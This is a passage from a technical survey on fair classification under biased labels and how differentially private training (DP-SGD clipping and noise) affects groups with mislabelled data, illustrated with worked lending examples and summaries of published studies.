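Equalised odds recovers h\* from missing records under the same conditions as equal opportunity, but not from flipped labels, for the reason the two-group example showed. Demographic parity fails when records are missing. If half of B is qualified and half of those qualified applicants' records disappear, a perfect rule approves only a third of the remaining B and violates the constraint. Blum and Stangl also dismiss demographic parity for flipped labels alone, which is a mistake because approval rates don't depend on labels. h\* therefore still satisfies the constraint, and with 30 wrong labels in the example, a lender using demographic parity also recovers the perfect rule.

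The result is different for risk scores than for yes-or-no decisions. *On Group Sufficiency Under Label Bias* studies the requirement that a given score correspond to the same risk in every group, and proves that enforcing it on biased labels necessarily makes the scores misleading about the true labels.

### Looser assumptions

Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, reach the same result in a way that makes it easier to see why it holds. Flipped labels and missing records change each person's recorded chance of being positive, but not the order of people within a group. The best rule under equal opportunity is a cut-off for each group, so the bias can only move the cut-offs. In Blum and Stangl's model, everyone's true chance of being positive is either η or 1 − η, and any cut-off between these two values gives the same decisions.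 The two inequalities hold exactly when both groups' cut-offs fall between them, so the inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient.

Real applicants don't leave such a gap. Sharma and Deshpande first let the noise vary from person to person, up to a maximum below one half. This extension needs an assumption they don't state. Suppose h\* approves half of each group, with noise of 10% throughout A and 20% throughout B. Then 50% of the true labels in each group are positive, as the theorem requires, but h\* has a true positive rate of 90% in A and 80% in B, so it violates equal opportunity.

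For arbitrary populations, letting the classifier abstain on uncertain cases recreates the gap. If the best abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, training on the biased data under that constraint gives the same decisions on those cases. A lender would still need people to judge the cases where the classifier abstains.

Another theorem covers restricted families of models, provided that small changes in the label probabilities would not change which model is best. If B is a fifth of the population, no records are missing and the best model stays best under changes of 5%, this theorem allows a flip rate of up to 25%, far less than the original does.

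The paper also gives exact conditions under which demographic parity recovers h\*. They confirm that it can do so when labels are flipped. For missing records, the conditions contradict the counterexample above, because the formula treats the mix of features in B as unchanged.

Bias can also build up over repeated rounds, a case Sharma and Deshpande study for data pipelines. Suppose the groups are equally large, η is 20%, and each round flips 30% of B's remaining positive labels. The first inequality then requires a total flip rate below 75%. The total is 66% after three rounds and 76% after four, so equal opportunity stops working in the fourth round.

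### Correcting the loss with known flip rates

A lender that knows the flip rates can correct for the errors without a fairness constraint by changing the loss function so that, on average, training on the recorded labels is the same as training on the true ones. Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2023), in *Mitigating Label Bias via Decoupled Confident Learning*, attribute this kind of surrogate loss to Natarajan and colleagues (2013).

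For one group, write e₁ for the flip rate among the truly positive and e₀ for the flip rate among the truly negative. Let L₁ be the ordinary loss of a prediction when the label is 1, and L₀ its loss when the label is 0. The corrected losses are

for a recorded positive: [(1 − e₀)L₁ − e₁L₀] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

for a recorded negative: [(1 − e₁)L₀ − e₀L₁] / (1 − e₀ − e₁)

A truly positive person has a positive recorded label with probability 1 − e₁ and a negative one with probability e₁. Averaging the two lines with these weights cancels L₀ and leaves L₁. In the same way, the average for a truly negative person is L₀.

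In the original two-group example, e₁ is 0.3 and e₀ is 0 in group B. Count an error as a loss of 1 and a correct decision as 0. For the 50 members of B with x = 1, the corrected losses are:

| Recorded label | People | Loss each if approved | Loss each if rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 35 | −0.43 | 1.43 |
| Negative | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The totals equal the loss on the true labels, where approving these 50 people causes no errors and rejecting them causes 50. For the people with x = 0, the corrected loss is the same as the ordinary one. The match is exact here because exactly 30% of the labels are wrong. With random errors, the totals match on average. The result becomes less stable as e₀ + e₁ approaches 1, because the lender divides by a number close to zero.

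The correction matters most for a lender that uses probabilities. It raises the estimated chance of repayment for qualified people in B from 70% to 100%. If the lender wrongly believes the flip rate is 10%, the estimate rises only to 78%, and a cut-off of 80% still excludes all of them. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) treats the flip rates as settings to tune during training, but many different rates are often consistent with the recorded labels alone.

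A fairness constraint on recorded labels needs its own correction, so Wang and colleagues combine surrogate losses with surrogate constraints. The lender can use the relation from the previous section to convert recorded error rates into true ones, and constrain those. In the example, the perfect rule's recorded false positive rate of 23% in B converts to the true rate of 0, so the rule passes equalised odds.

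Both corrections work because large positive and negative terms cancel, and the clipping step in DP-SGD can disturb this balance.

### Peer loss, for unknown flip rates

Peer loss, which Yang Liu and Hongyi Guo introduced in 2020, does not require the flip rates. From the loss on each person's own label, it subtracts the loss from comparing a random person's prediction with another random person's label:

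peer loss = loss(Ŷᵢ, Ỹᵢ) − loss(Ŷⱼ, Ỹₖ)

Here i is the person in question, and j and k are drawn separately at random. The second term penalises a model for agreeing with the labels just because it predicts the most common label.

When the loss counts errors, the average peer loss is −2 times the covariance between decisions and labels. Flipping labels at rates e₀ and e₁ that depend only on the true label multiplies this covariance by 1 − e₀ − e₁. As long as that factor is positive, the same rule minimizes peer loss on the recorded and true labels.

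With 30 wrong labels in B, rejecting everyone has a peer loss of 0. The perfect rule disagrees with 30% of B's labels, while its predictions disagree with randomly paired labels 50% of the time, so its peer loss is −0.2. The perfect rule therefore has the lower peer loss without a fairness constraint or any data from A.

The method has two limits. First, the multiplier differs between groups, so a lender fitting one rule for everybody would give B's errors too little weight. Second, the rule with the highest covariance is not always the most accurate. It approves people whose chance of being positive is above their group's average, while the most accurate rule approves people whose chance is above 50%. The two rules are the same if half the group is truly positive, or if the features predict the outcome perfectly, as they do in the example.

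### Reweighting assumes another kind of bias

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, give some records more weight and leave the labels and the loss function unchanged. They assume that the true labels satisfy the chosen fairness criterion. They also assume that whoever assigned the recorded labels tried to be accurate, so the recorded label probabilities are as close to the true ones as a given amount of bias allows. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

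For demographic parity, these assumptions imply that each person's odds of a positive recorded label are their true odds multiplied by a constant shared by everyone in their group. The right weights cancel that constant. Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted records is equivalent to training on the true labels, although with a somewhat different mix of features.

Their algorithm finds the weights by trial and error. It trains a model and compares approval rates. If B's rate is too low, it gives more weight to B's recorded positives and less to B's recorded negatives, then retrains. It repeats this for a fixed number of rounds.

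Random flips do not follow this formula. Suppose two people in B have true repayment chances of 90% and 50%, and a 30% flip rate lowers their recorded chances to 63% and 35%. The weight that restores the first person's chance to 90% raises the second's to 74%, so reweighting overrates the borderline applicant.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) show in *How to be fair?* that missing records, by contrast, multiply the odds by a constant factor. They point out that an older reweighting method, by Kamiran and Calders, also undoes a form of selection bias rather than label bias.

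Blum and Stangl's simpler reweighting can still recover yes-or-no decisions from flipped labels, because a decision depends only on which side of a cut-off the score falls. The method gives B's recorded positives enough weight to match the ratio of positives to negatives in A. In the example with 30 wrong labels, that weight is 4, so the 20 recorded positives with x = 1 count as 80 and outweigh the 30 negatives. The method can fail if records are also missing. Suppose B has 30 qualified and 90 unqualified people, half the qualified have wrong labels, and two thirds of the unqualified are missing from the data. The data then show 15 positives among 60 people. If a quarter of A is also positive, the method leaves the weights unchanged, even though only half of B's qualified people have a positive label. Training with an equal opportunity constraint would still produce the right rule.

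### Choosing a worldview

Biased records can have more than one explanation. Perhaps all 50 members of B with x = 1 would repay, and 15 of them have wrong labels. Or perhaps the labels are right, and this group repays only 70% of the time. The records are identical in both cases, so any method that uses only these records has to assume something about the true labels. Researchers call such an assumption a worldview.

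Favier and colleagues calculate what two worldviews imply. In one, the groups have equal true rates of positives. In the other, people with the same features have the same chance of a positive label, whatever their group. Under the first, the true rate must lie between two limits that the recorded data determine:

lower limit = 1 − (recorded share of negatives) / (highest recorded chance of a negative label)

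upper limit = (recorded share of positives) / (highest recorded chance of a positive label)

The "highest chance" is the highest for any combination of features in the group. In the two-group example, the limits are both 50% for A, and 35% and 50% for B. If the groups share a rate, it must therefore be 50%, which gives a flip rate of 0.3, provided that labels are right more often than wrong. An exact answer like this is unusual and depends on A's features predicting its labels perfectly. In one of the paper's small data sets, the true rate could be anywhere from one third to two thirds, and each value implies different flip rates.

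A lender can also plan for the worst case instead of picking one value. *Fair Learning with Biased Labels* (Liou, 2026), a poster at an ICML 2026 affinity event, takes this minimax approach. It assumes that group-dependent noise corrupted the labels of an unbiased distribution, and it optimises for the worst case among the unbiased distributions that could lie behind the data. To do this, the method minimises the observed risk, which is the average loss on the recorded labels, minus a correction that a developer can calculate from the biased data alone using an explicit formula. In tests on semi-synthetic data, the method improved both accuracy and fairness on the unbiased distribution compared with unconstrained training. The method relies on its assumption about the noise instead of known flip rates, so if that assumption is wrong, the correction can be wrong too.

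### Cleaning the labels

Some methods search for individual records whose labels are probably wrong. Decoupled confident learning, proposed by Li and colleagues, assumes that labeling errors depend only on group and true label. It trains a separate model for each group to predict the chance of a positive label. Within each group, it then deletes recorded negatives whose predicted chance is at least the average for recorded positives, and recorded positives whose predicted chance is no higher than the average for recorded negatives.

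In the two-group example, the predicted chance of being labelled qualified in B is 70% for people with x = 1 and 0 for the others. It averages 70% among people labelled qualified and 16% among those labelled unqualified, so the method deletes exactly the 15 wrongly labelled records. But the method also leaves B with 35 qualified people out of 85, so it replaces label bias with under-representation of qualified people. Equal opportunity can still work in that case, but demographic parity would now be misleading.

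Li and colleagues tested the method on hate speech aimed at young adults or at seniors. The data had ordinary labels from a single survey question and better ones from a measure with eight dimensions. Their method had similar precision to standard confident learning, which uses one model for everyone, but found more of the wrong labels. In a simulation where the errors differed between groups, the standard method left the disadvantaged group with a higher share of positives mislabelled as negative than random deletion did.

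*GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) changes suspicious labels instead of deleting them. It uses a model's confidence, a graph that connects people with similar features, and an incentive towards demographic parity. It therefore relies on similar people having similar true labels and, like reweighting, on roughly equal true rates across groups.

### Tests against better labels

Many experiments in this field are semi-synthetic. Researchers take real records, change some labels according to a rule they choose, and treat the originals as the truth. Jiang and Nachum did this with MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. They relabelled a random 20% of the training images as the digit 2, then constrained the model to predict 2 at the true rate of 10%. Accuracy measured against the true labels was 88.2% for ordinary training on the altered labels, 96.2% for their method, and 97.9% for training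 on the true labels.

Such a test can show whether a method works on a known type of error with limited data, but not whether a bank's or a hospital's labels contain that type of error. The original labels may also be biased, and researchers often give the method information that a real user would lack, such as the 10% rate here. Jiang and Nachum's other experiments, on five standard data sets, use only recorded labels. On the Adult data, their method cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004 while the error rate on the recorded labels rose from 14.2% to 16.5%, but these figures don't measure accuracy on the true labels, which may have risen or fallen.

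Favier and colleagues used fully artificial data so that they could add label bias and selection bias separately. Their theory predicts that forcing equal approval rates works for label bias but overcorrects when records are missing. For example, suppose half the people in B each have a 90% chance of being qualified and the other half 10%, and half the qualified people then disappear from the data. A model that gives each person's true chance correctly would average 39% for the remaining members of B, compared with 50% for a group A with the same true chances and no missing records, so forcing the two averages to match would make a correct model wrong.

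The experiments matched this prediction for adversarial debiasing, which trains a model so that a second model cannot predict a person's group from its output. It performed best overall under label bias but poorly under selection bias. Reweighting did worse than expected even on selection bias, the problem it should suit best. The researchers could not explain this, though they suspect that random forests, the type of model they used, are not very sensitive to weights.

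Real data with two sets of labels are better evidence, because nobody designed the errors to suit a method. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) used one such data set, SchoolPerformance, which covers 856 students. Its biased labels are people's predictions of how the students would do at school, and its better labels are the actual outcomes. The researchers trained models on the human predictions with several fairness methods at different strengths, then scored each model against both sets of labels.

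Models showed the usual trade-off when evaluated against the human predictions, losing accuracy as they became fairer, but accuracy and fairness rose together when evaluated against the actual outcomes. The ranking of the methods also reversed, with those that had the better trade-off on the biased labels doing worse on the actual outcomes. This may be because a method can score well on biased labels by preserving more of their bias. A developer who had only the human predictions would tend to choose the wrong method.

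However, the data set is small, and the results are averages over only five random splits. Defrance and colleagues acknowledge that the actual outcomes probably contain some bias too. They call for more data sets with two sets of labels, because existing ones are rare and often small.

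## How clipping and noise act on biased labels

The methods described so far assume that training can find the model that best fits the records, which private training deliberately prevents. Its standard algorithm, DP-SGD, limits each record's influence on the model and then adds random noise. Both steps follow the same rule for every group, but they can affect a group with biased labels very differently from a group with accurate ones.

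### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent draws a random batch of records and computes a gradient for each. The gradient is a list of numbers, one per model parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss on that record rises fastest. Its length, or norm, measures how steeply the loss rises. The algorithm averages the gradients, moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and repeats.

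DP-SGD adds clipping and noise. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at the Calibration of Differentially Private Learners*, set out a single step, which amounts to this:

1. Compute the gradient g of each record in the batch.
2. Clip it. If its norm is greater than a bound C, scale it down to length C: clip(g) = g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
3. Add up the clipped gradients, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to each parameter's total.
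4. Divide by the number of records n in the batch, and update the model with step size s:

new parameters = old parameters − (s/n) × (sum of clipped gradients + noise)

Noise can hide a person's contribution only if that contribution has a limited size, so clipping comes first. The developer then calculates ε and δ from the number of steps, the share of the data in each batch, and σ. For a fixed ε, taking more steps requires more noise at each step.

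In the two-group example, a cell is everyone with the same group and the same x, and each cell has its own parameter θ. A logistic model turns θ into an estimated chance of repayment, p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). A record's gradient is p − 1 if its recorded label is positive and p if it is negative. Training starts at θ = 0, where every estimate is 50%. The batch contains all 200 records, with C = 0.3 and σ = 10.

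| | Qualified people in A | Qualified people in B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded positives, each with gradient −0.5 | 50 | 35 |
| Recorded negatives, each with gradient +0.5 | 0 | 15 |
| Sum before clipping | −25 | −10 |
| Sum after clipping at 0.3 | −15 | −6 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 3 | 3 |
| Chance that noise reverses the sum | 3 in 10 million | 2.3% |

A negative sum raises the estimate, so the step should move both groups towards approval. The noise is equally large for both, but the 15 wrong labels in B cancel 15 of the right ones, leaving a weaker signal that the noise can more easily outweigh.

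### Noise and a smaller margin

A simpler private rule shows how noise affects final decisions. For each cell, the lender subtracts the number of recorded negatives from the number of recorded positives, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and approves everyone in the cell if the result is above zero. Adding one person changes the difference in one cell by 1, so the rule satisfies ε-differential privacy. Unlike randomised response, it leaves the recorded labels unchanged.

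Without noise, the margin for qualified people is 50 in A and 35 − 15 = 20 in B, and the lender approves both cells. With noise, a cell with a positive margin loses its loans with probability

½ × exp(−ε × margin)

| Privacy budget ε | Chance of refusal, qualified in A | Chance of refusal, qualified in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | practically 0 | 1 in a billion | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 6.8% | 6.4 points |
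| 0.03 | 11.2% | 27.4% | 16.3 points |
| 0.01 | 30.3% | 40.9% | 10.6 points |

The lender draws the noise once per cell, so at ε = 0.1 it has a 6.8% chance of refusing all 50 qualified people in B together. The gap between the groups is widest near ε = 0.03. With even stronger privacy, both decisions approach a coin toss, and the gap narrows because everyone's decision gets worse.

The groups are equally large and equally qualified, so label bias alone causes this gap. If a cell has N qualified people and a flip rate of e, its margin is N × (1 − 2e). B's 50 qualified people therefore get the same protection from noise as 20 people with accurate labels would.

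The problem can also disappear when the groups are large. With 5,000 qualified people in each group and the same 30% flip rate, B's margin is 2,000, and noise at ε = 0.1 will practically never reverse the decision. The flip rate would have to be about 49.9% for the margin to fall to 10 and the chance of refusal to rise to 18%. Large lenders can still have the problem, though, because a model that uses many features divides people into many small cells.

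A flip rate above one half reverses the effect. If 35 of B's 50 qualified people have negative labels, the margin is −20 and the non-private rule always refuses them. The private rule approves them 6.8% of the time at ε = 0.1, so privacy slightly reduces the harm. This happens because the noise makes the lender's decision less reliable, not because it contains any information about who is qualified.

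According to a survey by Fioretto and colleagues, privacy noise that averages to zero leaves a public decision correct on average if the decision is a linear function of the data. Decisions that use thresholds or curved formulas are generally not correct on average, and their errors differ between the people or places concerned. The survey cites school funding based on census counts with added privacy noise, where some districts systematically received more than they were due and others less.

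### Clipping exaggerates the commoner label

Training the logistic model for the qualified people in B without noise, until it stops changing, isolates the effect of clipping. Without clipping, the estimate settles at 70%, where the upward and downward pushes balance. Each of the 35 recorded positives pushes it up with force 0.3 and each of the 15 recorded negatives pushes it down with force 0.7, for a total of 10.5 in each direction.

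Clipping at 0.3 cuts each negative's force to 0.3, for a total of 4.5. The estimate then rises to 87%, where the 35 positives exert the same total force. If B's cell has 15 positives and 35 negatives instead, clipping lowers the estimate from 30% to 13%. In general, once the clipping bound C affects the result, the estimated chance of the rarer label is C times the ratio of rarer to more common labels.

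| Clipping bound C | 35 positives, 15 negatives | 15 positives, 35 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no effect) | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 87% | 13% |
| 0.1 | 96% | 4% |

All these people would repay, so the correct estimate is 100% in both columns. In the first column, clipping mostly weakens wrong labels, which moves the model's estimate closer to 100%. A lender with a cut-off of 80% would refuse B's qualified people if the estimate were 70% but approve them if it were 87%. In the second column, clipping weakens the 15 labels that are right. A bank that sends every applicant above 20% to a loan officer would consider these people if the estimate were 30% but not if it were 13%.

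The first column shows an improvement only if the 15 negative labels are wrong. If they are right, clipping makes the model underestimate the lender's risk.

These constructed calculations leave out a lot. The first uses a counting rule instead of DP-SGD, and the second has no noise. Neither includes random batches, features that predict repayment imperfectly, or errors that depend on features. Both give each cell its own parameter, so one group's records never affect another group's estimate.

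With shared parameters, clipping can even reverse a decision. *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (Song, Steinke and colleagues, 2020) describes a logistic regression with one feature and one parameter. For every record with x = 1 and a negative label, there are two records with x = ½ and positive labels. Ordinary training gives everyone a 50% chance of being positive. Clipping at 0.2 makes every record's initial gradient the same size, so the two positive records outweigh the negative one. By the paper's formula, the trained model gives people with x = 1 a 94% chance of being positive, although they all have negative labels.

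Song and colleagues prove that, in their example, the extra loss from tight clipping stays above a fixed level however large the number of records, n, whereas a sufficiently large clipping bound lets it shrink in proportion to 1/n. They also show that clipping in a two-class logistic model replaces the steep parts of each record's loss with straight lines, and training then finds the best model for this altered loss. *Differentially private inference via noisy optimization* (2021) confirms the lasting bias in a simulation with 400 repetitions at each sample size. Clipped logistic regression gave biased parameters at every size, while clipped linear regression with symmetric errors did not.

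*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) shows that the bias from clipping can be zero when gradients are distributed symmetrically. A cell with 25 positives and 25 negatives meets that condition, and its estimate stays at 50% for any clipping threshold C. When a cell's true labels all agree, one-sided label errors make its gradients asymmetric, so clipping can bias the estimate.

### Overconfident models, and a repair that restores the bias

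Zhang and colleagues found the same exaggeration in realistic models. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. On QNLI, a language task, private training at ε = 8 lowered accuracy from 91% to 85% and raised calibration error from 2.8% to 14.9%. In their language and image experiments, the private models gave nearly all cases a confidence close to 100%.

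They also tested the two parts of DP-SGD, clipping and noise, separately. Raising the clipping bound at a fixed ε improved calibration with little effect on accuracy, and training with noise but no clipping greatly reduced the calibration error. This is good evidence that clipping is the main cause of the poor calibration. Lower accuracy doesn't explain the result, because the private models remained worse calibrated than non-private models stopped early to match their accuracy.

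The remedy is to hold back a tenth of the data and use it to privately fit a small correction to the model's confidence. Because the two parts don't overlap, the correction doesn't increase ε. On QNLI, one version reduced the calibration error to 3.1%.

This repair matches the model's confidence to the recorded labels. When those labels are biased, a correction flexible enough to fit B's cell would move the estimate from 87% back to 70%, and the lender with a cut-off of 80% would again refuse all of B's qualified people.

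### Clipping can cancel a label correction

The previous section described a corrected loss for lenders who know the flip rates. It works by giving some records larger gradients, which are the ones DP-SGD clips.

If 35 of B's 50 qualified people have negative labels, the flip rate is 0.7. The corrected loss gives each of the 15 recorded positives a gradient of −(3.33 − p), while each recorded negative keeps its gradient of p. The positives outweigh the negatives until the estimate reaches 100%, which is correct. But if DP-SGD clips at 0.3, each positive's gradient shrinks to a magnitude of 0.3, and the estimate settles at 13%, the same as with clipping and no correction.

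In this model, a clipping bound of C = 1 never affects the ordinary loss, but it limits the corrected estimate to 43%. The full correction requires C to be at least 2.33, which adds 2.33 times as much noise as C = 1 because the noise has standard deviation σC. Clipping does less damage to the correction when fewer labels are flipped. At a flip rate of 0.3, the correction still works even with a bound of 0.3, because the recorded positives outnumber the negatives and their corrected gradients never become small.

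### Excessive risk

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, offer a more general account of why private training costs some groups more than others. They measure the cost to a group as its excessive risk:

excessive risk of group a = expected loss of the private model on a − loss of the non-private model on a

The expectation is over the random noise. A private model is fair by the paper's definition if every group has the same excessive risk. The excessive risk gap is the distance between a group's excessive risk and that of the whole population.

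They begin with output perturbation, a simpler method that trains a model normally and adds noise to the finished parameters. For smooth, convex losses, the gap is approximately

½ × noise variance × |Tr(H_a) − Tr(H)|

H_a is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on group a, H is the same matrix for everyone, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. The trace measures curvature, or how quickly the loss rises as the parameters move away from their best values, so a random shift of a given size raises the loss more where the curvature is higher.

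For a logistic model, a person's curvature is p(1 − p) × ‖x‖². It grows with the size of the person's features and is highest when the estimate p is 50%, on the decision boundary. In the two-group example, the curvature for each qualified person is close to 0 in A, where the estimates are close to 100%, and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in B, where they are 70%. Wrong labels have moved B's estimates towards the boundary, so the same noise harms B more.

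For one step of DP-SGD, Tran and colleagues split the excessive risk into two parts. Write g_a for the average gradient of group a, g for the average over everyone, and ḡ for that average after clipping. The main part of the clipping term is

s × (⟨g_a, g⟩ − ⟨g_a, ḡ⟩)

The product ⟨g_a, g⟩ measures how much a step along g reduces the loss on group a, so the term is the progress that the group loses because of clipping. The full clipping term also contains a curvature correction, which was almost always smaller in the researchers' experiments. The noise term is

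½ × s² × Tr(H_a) × C²σ²

where Cσ is the standard deviation of the noise in the averaged gradient. A larger C therefore reduces the harm from clipping but increases the harm from noise.

In the theory, large gradients are the main reason clipping hurts a group, but the theorem behind this is weak. It gives a sufficient condition that few real data sets are likely to meet. For two equally large groups, one group's average gradient must be longer than 4.3 times the other's plus 6.7 times C. For a group that makes up 10% of the data, the factor is 24. The experiments provide stronger support, because groups with larger gradients and larger feature values did tend to have larger excessive risk. According to Fioretto and colleagues, this line of work also suggests that group size is not the main cause.

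In models with many parameters, clipping can also change the direction of the average gradient. *SoftAdaClip* (2025) summarises a 2022 analysis in which clipping shrank the minority's gradients more and pulled the average towards the majority's. The training settings affect whether gaps between the groups appear. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) cites work in which private training with well-chosen settings did not necessarily produce them.

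A more basic problem is that excessive risk depends on the labels in the data, so it can count an improvement as harm when those labels are wrong. The following table applies excessive risk to the clipping calculation for B's qualified people. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the label.

| Recorded labels | Estimate before and after clipping | Change in loss on recorded labels | Change in loss on true labels |
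|---|---|---|---|
| 35 positive, 15 negative | 70% → 87% | +0.10 | −0.22 |
| 15 positive, 35 negative | 30% → 13% | +0.10 | +0.85 |

The excessive risk is 0.10 in both rows, although clipping helps these people in the first and harms them badly in the second.

The same problem affects the proposed remedy, which adds two penalties to the training loss, one for group differences in the effect of clipping and one for group differences in curvature. On a bank marketing data set, well-chosen penalties lowered the excessive risk of both groups and narrowed the gap between them. Tran and colleagues say they don't know how best to choose the penalties and that the method slows training. With biased labels, a developer would also need to know whether the gap being closed was harmful.

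### Two-layer networks

Most of this theory requires a smooth loss, and part of it requires a convex one. Neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, satisfy neither condition. Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, analyse DP-SGD for a small ReLU network. Each input in their model has two patches, one with a feature that identifies the class and one with random background. Each of the two classes has a common feature and a rare one, so there are four groups.

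Their central quantity is the feature-to-noise ratio, which is the size of a group's feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise. They prove an upper limit on each group's test loss that has three parts. One vanishes as training continues and another shrinks as the data set grows. The third comes from privacy and is proportional to

number of neurons / (group's share of the data × clipping factor × feature-to-noise ratio)

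The clipping factor is C divided by the combined size of the feature and the background, so it is smaller for groups whose gradients need more clipping. The limit therefore implies more harm to groups with weak features, heavily clipped gradients or a small share of the data. With a fixed privacy budget, longer training requires more noise, and the privacy part grows with the square root of the number of steps.

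Tran and colleagues find that groups with larger inputs suffer more, while Xu and Chen find that groups with larger features suffer less. These results don't necessarily conflict, because an input's total size includes background unrelated to the label, while Xu and Chen's feature size covers only the informative part. In their formula, a larger feature leads to more clipping, but the gain in the feature-to-noise ratio outweighs it. Xu and Chen also bound the total loss, not the increase caused by privacy.

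The experiments fit the theory but are only weak evidence for it. On synthetic data, groups with larger features had lower losses, and the gaps widened as the noise increased. But the group with the largest feature also had the most data (44%), and the group with the smallest had the least (11%), so the effect of feature size is hard to separate from the effect of group size. In another test, at ε = 3, Xu and Chen shrank the object in each image by adding a border. With the largest border, accuracy fell from 97% to 86% on handwritten digits and from 58% to 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. However, smaller objects would probably be harder to recognise even without private training.

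Xu and Chen's theorem does not cover biased labels, because their model assumes that every label is correct. Under the counting rule, a 30% flip rate had the same effect as losing 60% of the group. Nobody has proved that this carries over to the group's share in Xu and Chen's formula, but if it did, the privacy part of the limit would be 2.5 times as large for B as for A.

### Bounded adaptive clipping

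Much of the unequal harm comes from clipping, so one response is to choose the clipping bound more carefully. A developer could set a separate bound for each group, but Fioretto and colleagues note that this leaks more information and so requires more noise. Adaptive clipping instead adjusts a single bound during training. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (Zhao, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) shows how adaptive clipping can go wrong and proposes a simple fix.

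With the settings they used, the algorithm measures the share of gradients longer than 2.5 times the current bound, adds noise to this share, and updates the bound:

next C = max(lower limit, C × exp(0.2 × (share − 0.5)))

Earlier versions of the algorithm set no lower limit on the clipping bound C. As training proceeds, the model fits most records well and their gradients become short. The share of gradients longer than C falls below one half, so the algorithm lowers C, which can eventually approach zero. The algorithm also divides each clipped gradient by C, so even tiny gradients still move the model. But every record whose gradient is longer than C then has equal influence, so the update acts like a majority vote.

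Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a data set in which 60% of the values are around 0 and 40% are around 1. The mean is 0.4, but the unbounded method converges to 0. With a lower bound on C, the method comes close to 0.4. Measuring the share uses very little of the privacy budget, and increasing the gradient noise by about 0.5% offsets this.

They tested the repair on three image data sets and two sets of census records, and tuned every method separately. Skewed MNIST has about 600 training images of the digit 8 and about 6,000 of every other digit. Fashion MNIST has equally large classes, but some, such as coats and pullovers, are easy to confuse. On these two image sets, the lower limit improved accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points over unbounded adaptive clipping, by 7 points over automatic clipping, which rescales nearly all gradients to the same length,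 and by 5 points over a constant bound. For logistic regression on the census data, the method generally did as well as or better than the alternatives for both women and men.

The advantage was less consistent when the privacy budget was very small and also had to cover the search for good settings. The lower limit is another setting to choose, but fixing it at 0.1 gave close to the best results throughout.

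A lower limit on C helps B's qualified people when most of their labels are wrong, but hurts them when only a minority are. With 35 positive and 15 negative labels, only the 15 mislabelled records have long gradients near the end of training. They are 30% of the cell, so the unbounded method keeps reducing C by about 4% per step. Its estimate approaches the correct value of 100%, whereas a lower limit of 0.3 would hold it at 87%. With 15 positive and 35 negative labels, the unbounded estimate approaches 0, and the same limit holds it at 13%.

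A record can have a long gradient because it belongs to a rare or difficult group, or because its label is wrong. In Skewed MNIST, the researchers removed images of the digit 8 without changing any labels, so it made sense to preserve the long gradients. We can't assume that the labels in loan records are correct, and accuracy on the census data is measured against the recorded labels, whether or not they are correct.

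## What experiments show about private training and group disparities

The first experiments came before most of the theory. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan et al. (2019) trained the same neural networks with and without DP-SGD and compared how much accuracy each group lost.

The most controlled test in "Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy" used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The researchers cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit. Compared with ordinary training, private training at ε = 6.23 lowered accuracy on 8s from 97% to 77% and on 2s from 99% to 98%. Clipping alone and noise alone each lowered accuracy on 8s by only 4 points, so most of the drop came from combining them. The gap between the two digits was at least 20 points at every privacy budget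 tested. Longer training did not close it, and larger batches narrowed it but weakened privacy by raising ε.

MNIST's labels are accurate, so the model did worse on the 8s because it had too few examples, not because of label bias. By the counting rule in the previous section, cutting 5,851 images to 500 would be like mislabelling 46% of them. The experiment cannot show whether the two have the same effect under DP-SGD.

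The same paper also reports tests on less artificial data. When a network learned to classify faces by gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, private training reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned people. On photographs of animals, at ε = 4.67, the private model was nearly as accurate as the ordinary one on large classes but much less accurate on small ones. Reptiles were an exception, a small class that both models recognised well, so class size alone does not determine how much accuracy is lost. These tests measured accuracy against the labels supplied with the photographs.

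A test on Twitter posts is more relevant to label bias. It used 60,000 posts in standard American English and 1,000 in African American English. Private models at ε = 3.87 and 8.99 lost far more accuracy on the African American English posts. The researchers labeled sentiment using a rule based on emojis and special symbols, which could be wrong more often for one dialect, and they had no better labels to check it against. To speed up training, they also added an artificial emoji to 90% of the posts that identified both sentiment and dialect, so the drop may mostly reflect how well a private model learns a symbol that occurs in about 450 posts.

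### Fine-tuning on stereotyped text

Label bias does the most damage under clipping when the correct labels are the rarer ones, as when only 15 of B's 50 qualified people have a positive label. Text is similar if most sentences follow a stereotype and few contradict it. In *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning*, Srivastava, Mardziel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned DistilGPT2, a small language model, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it complete pairs of prompts that differed only in a gendered word, and used an automatic classifier to score the toxicity of the completions.

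| Model | Toxicity, male prompts | Toxicity, female prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.074 | 0.092 | 0.018 |
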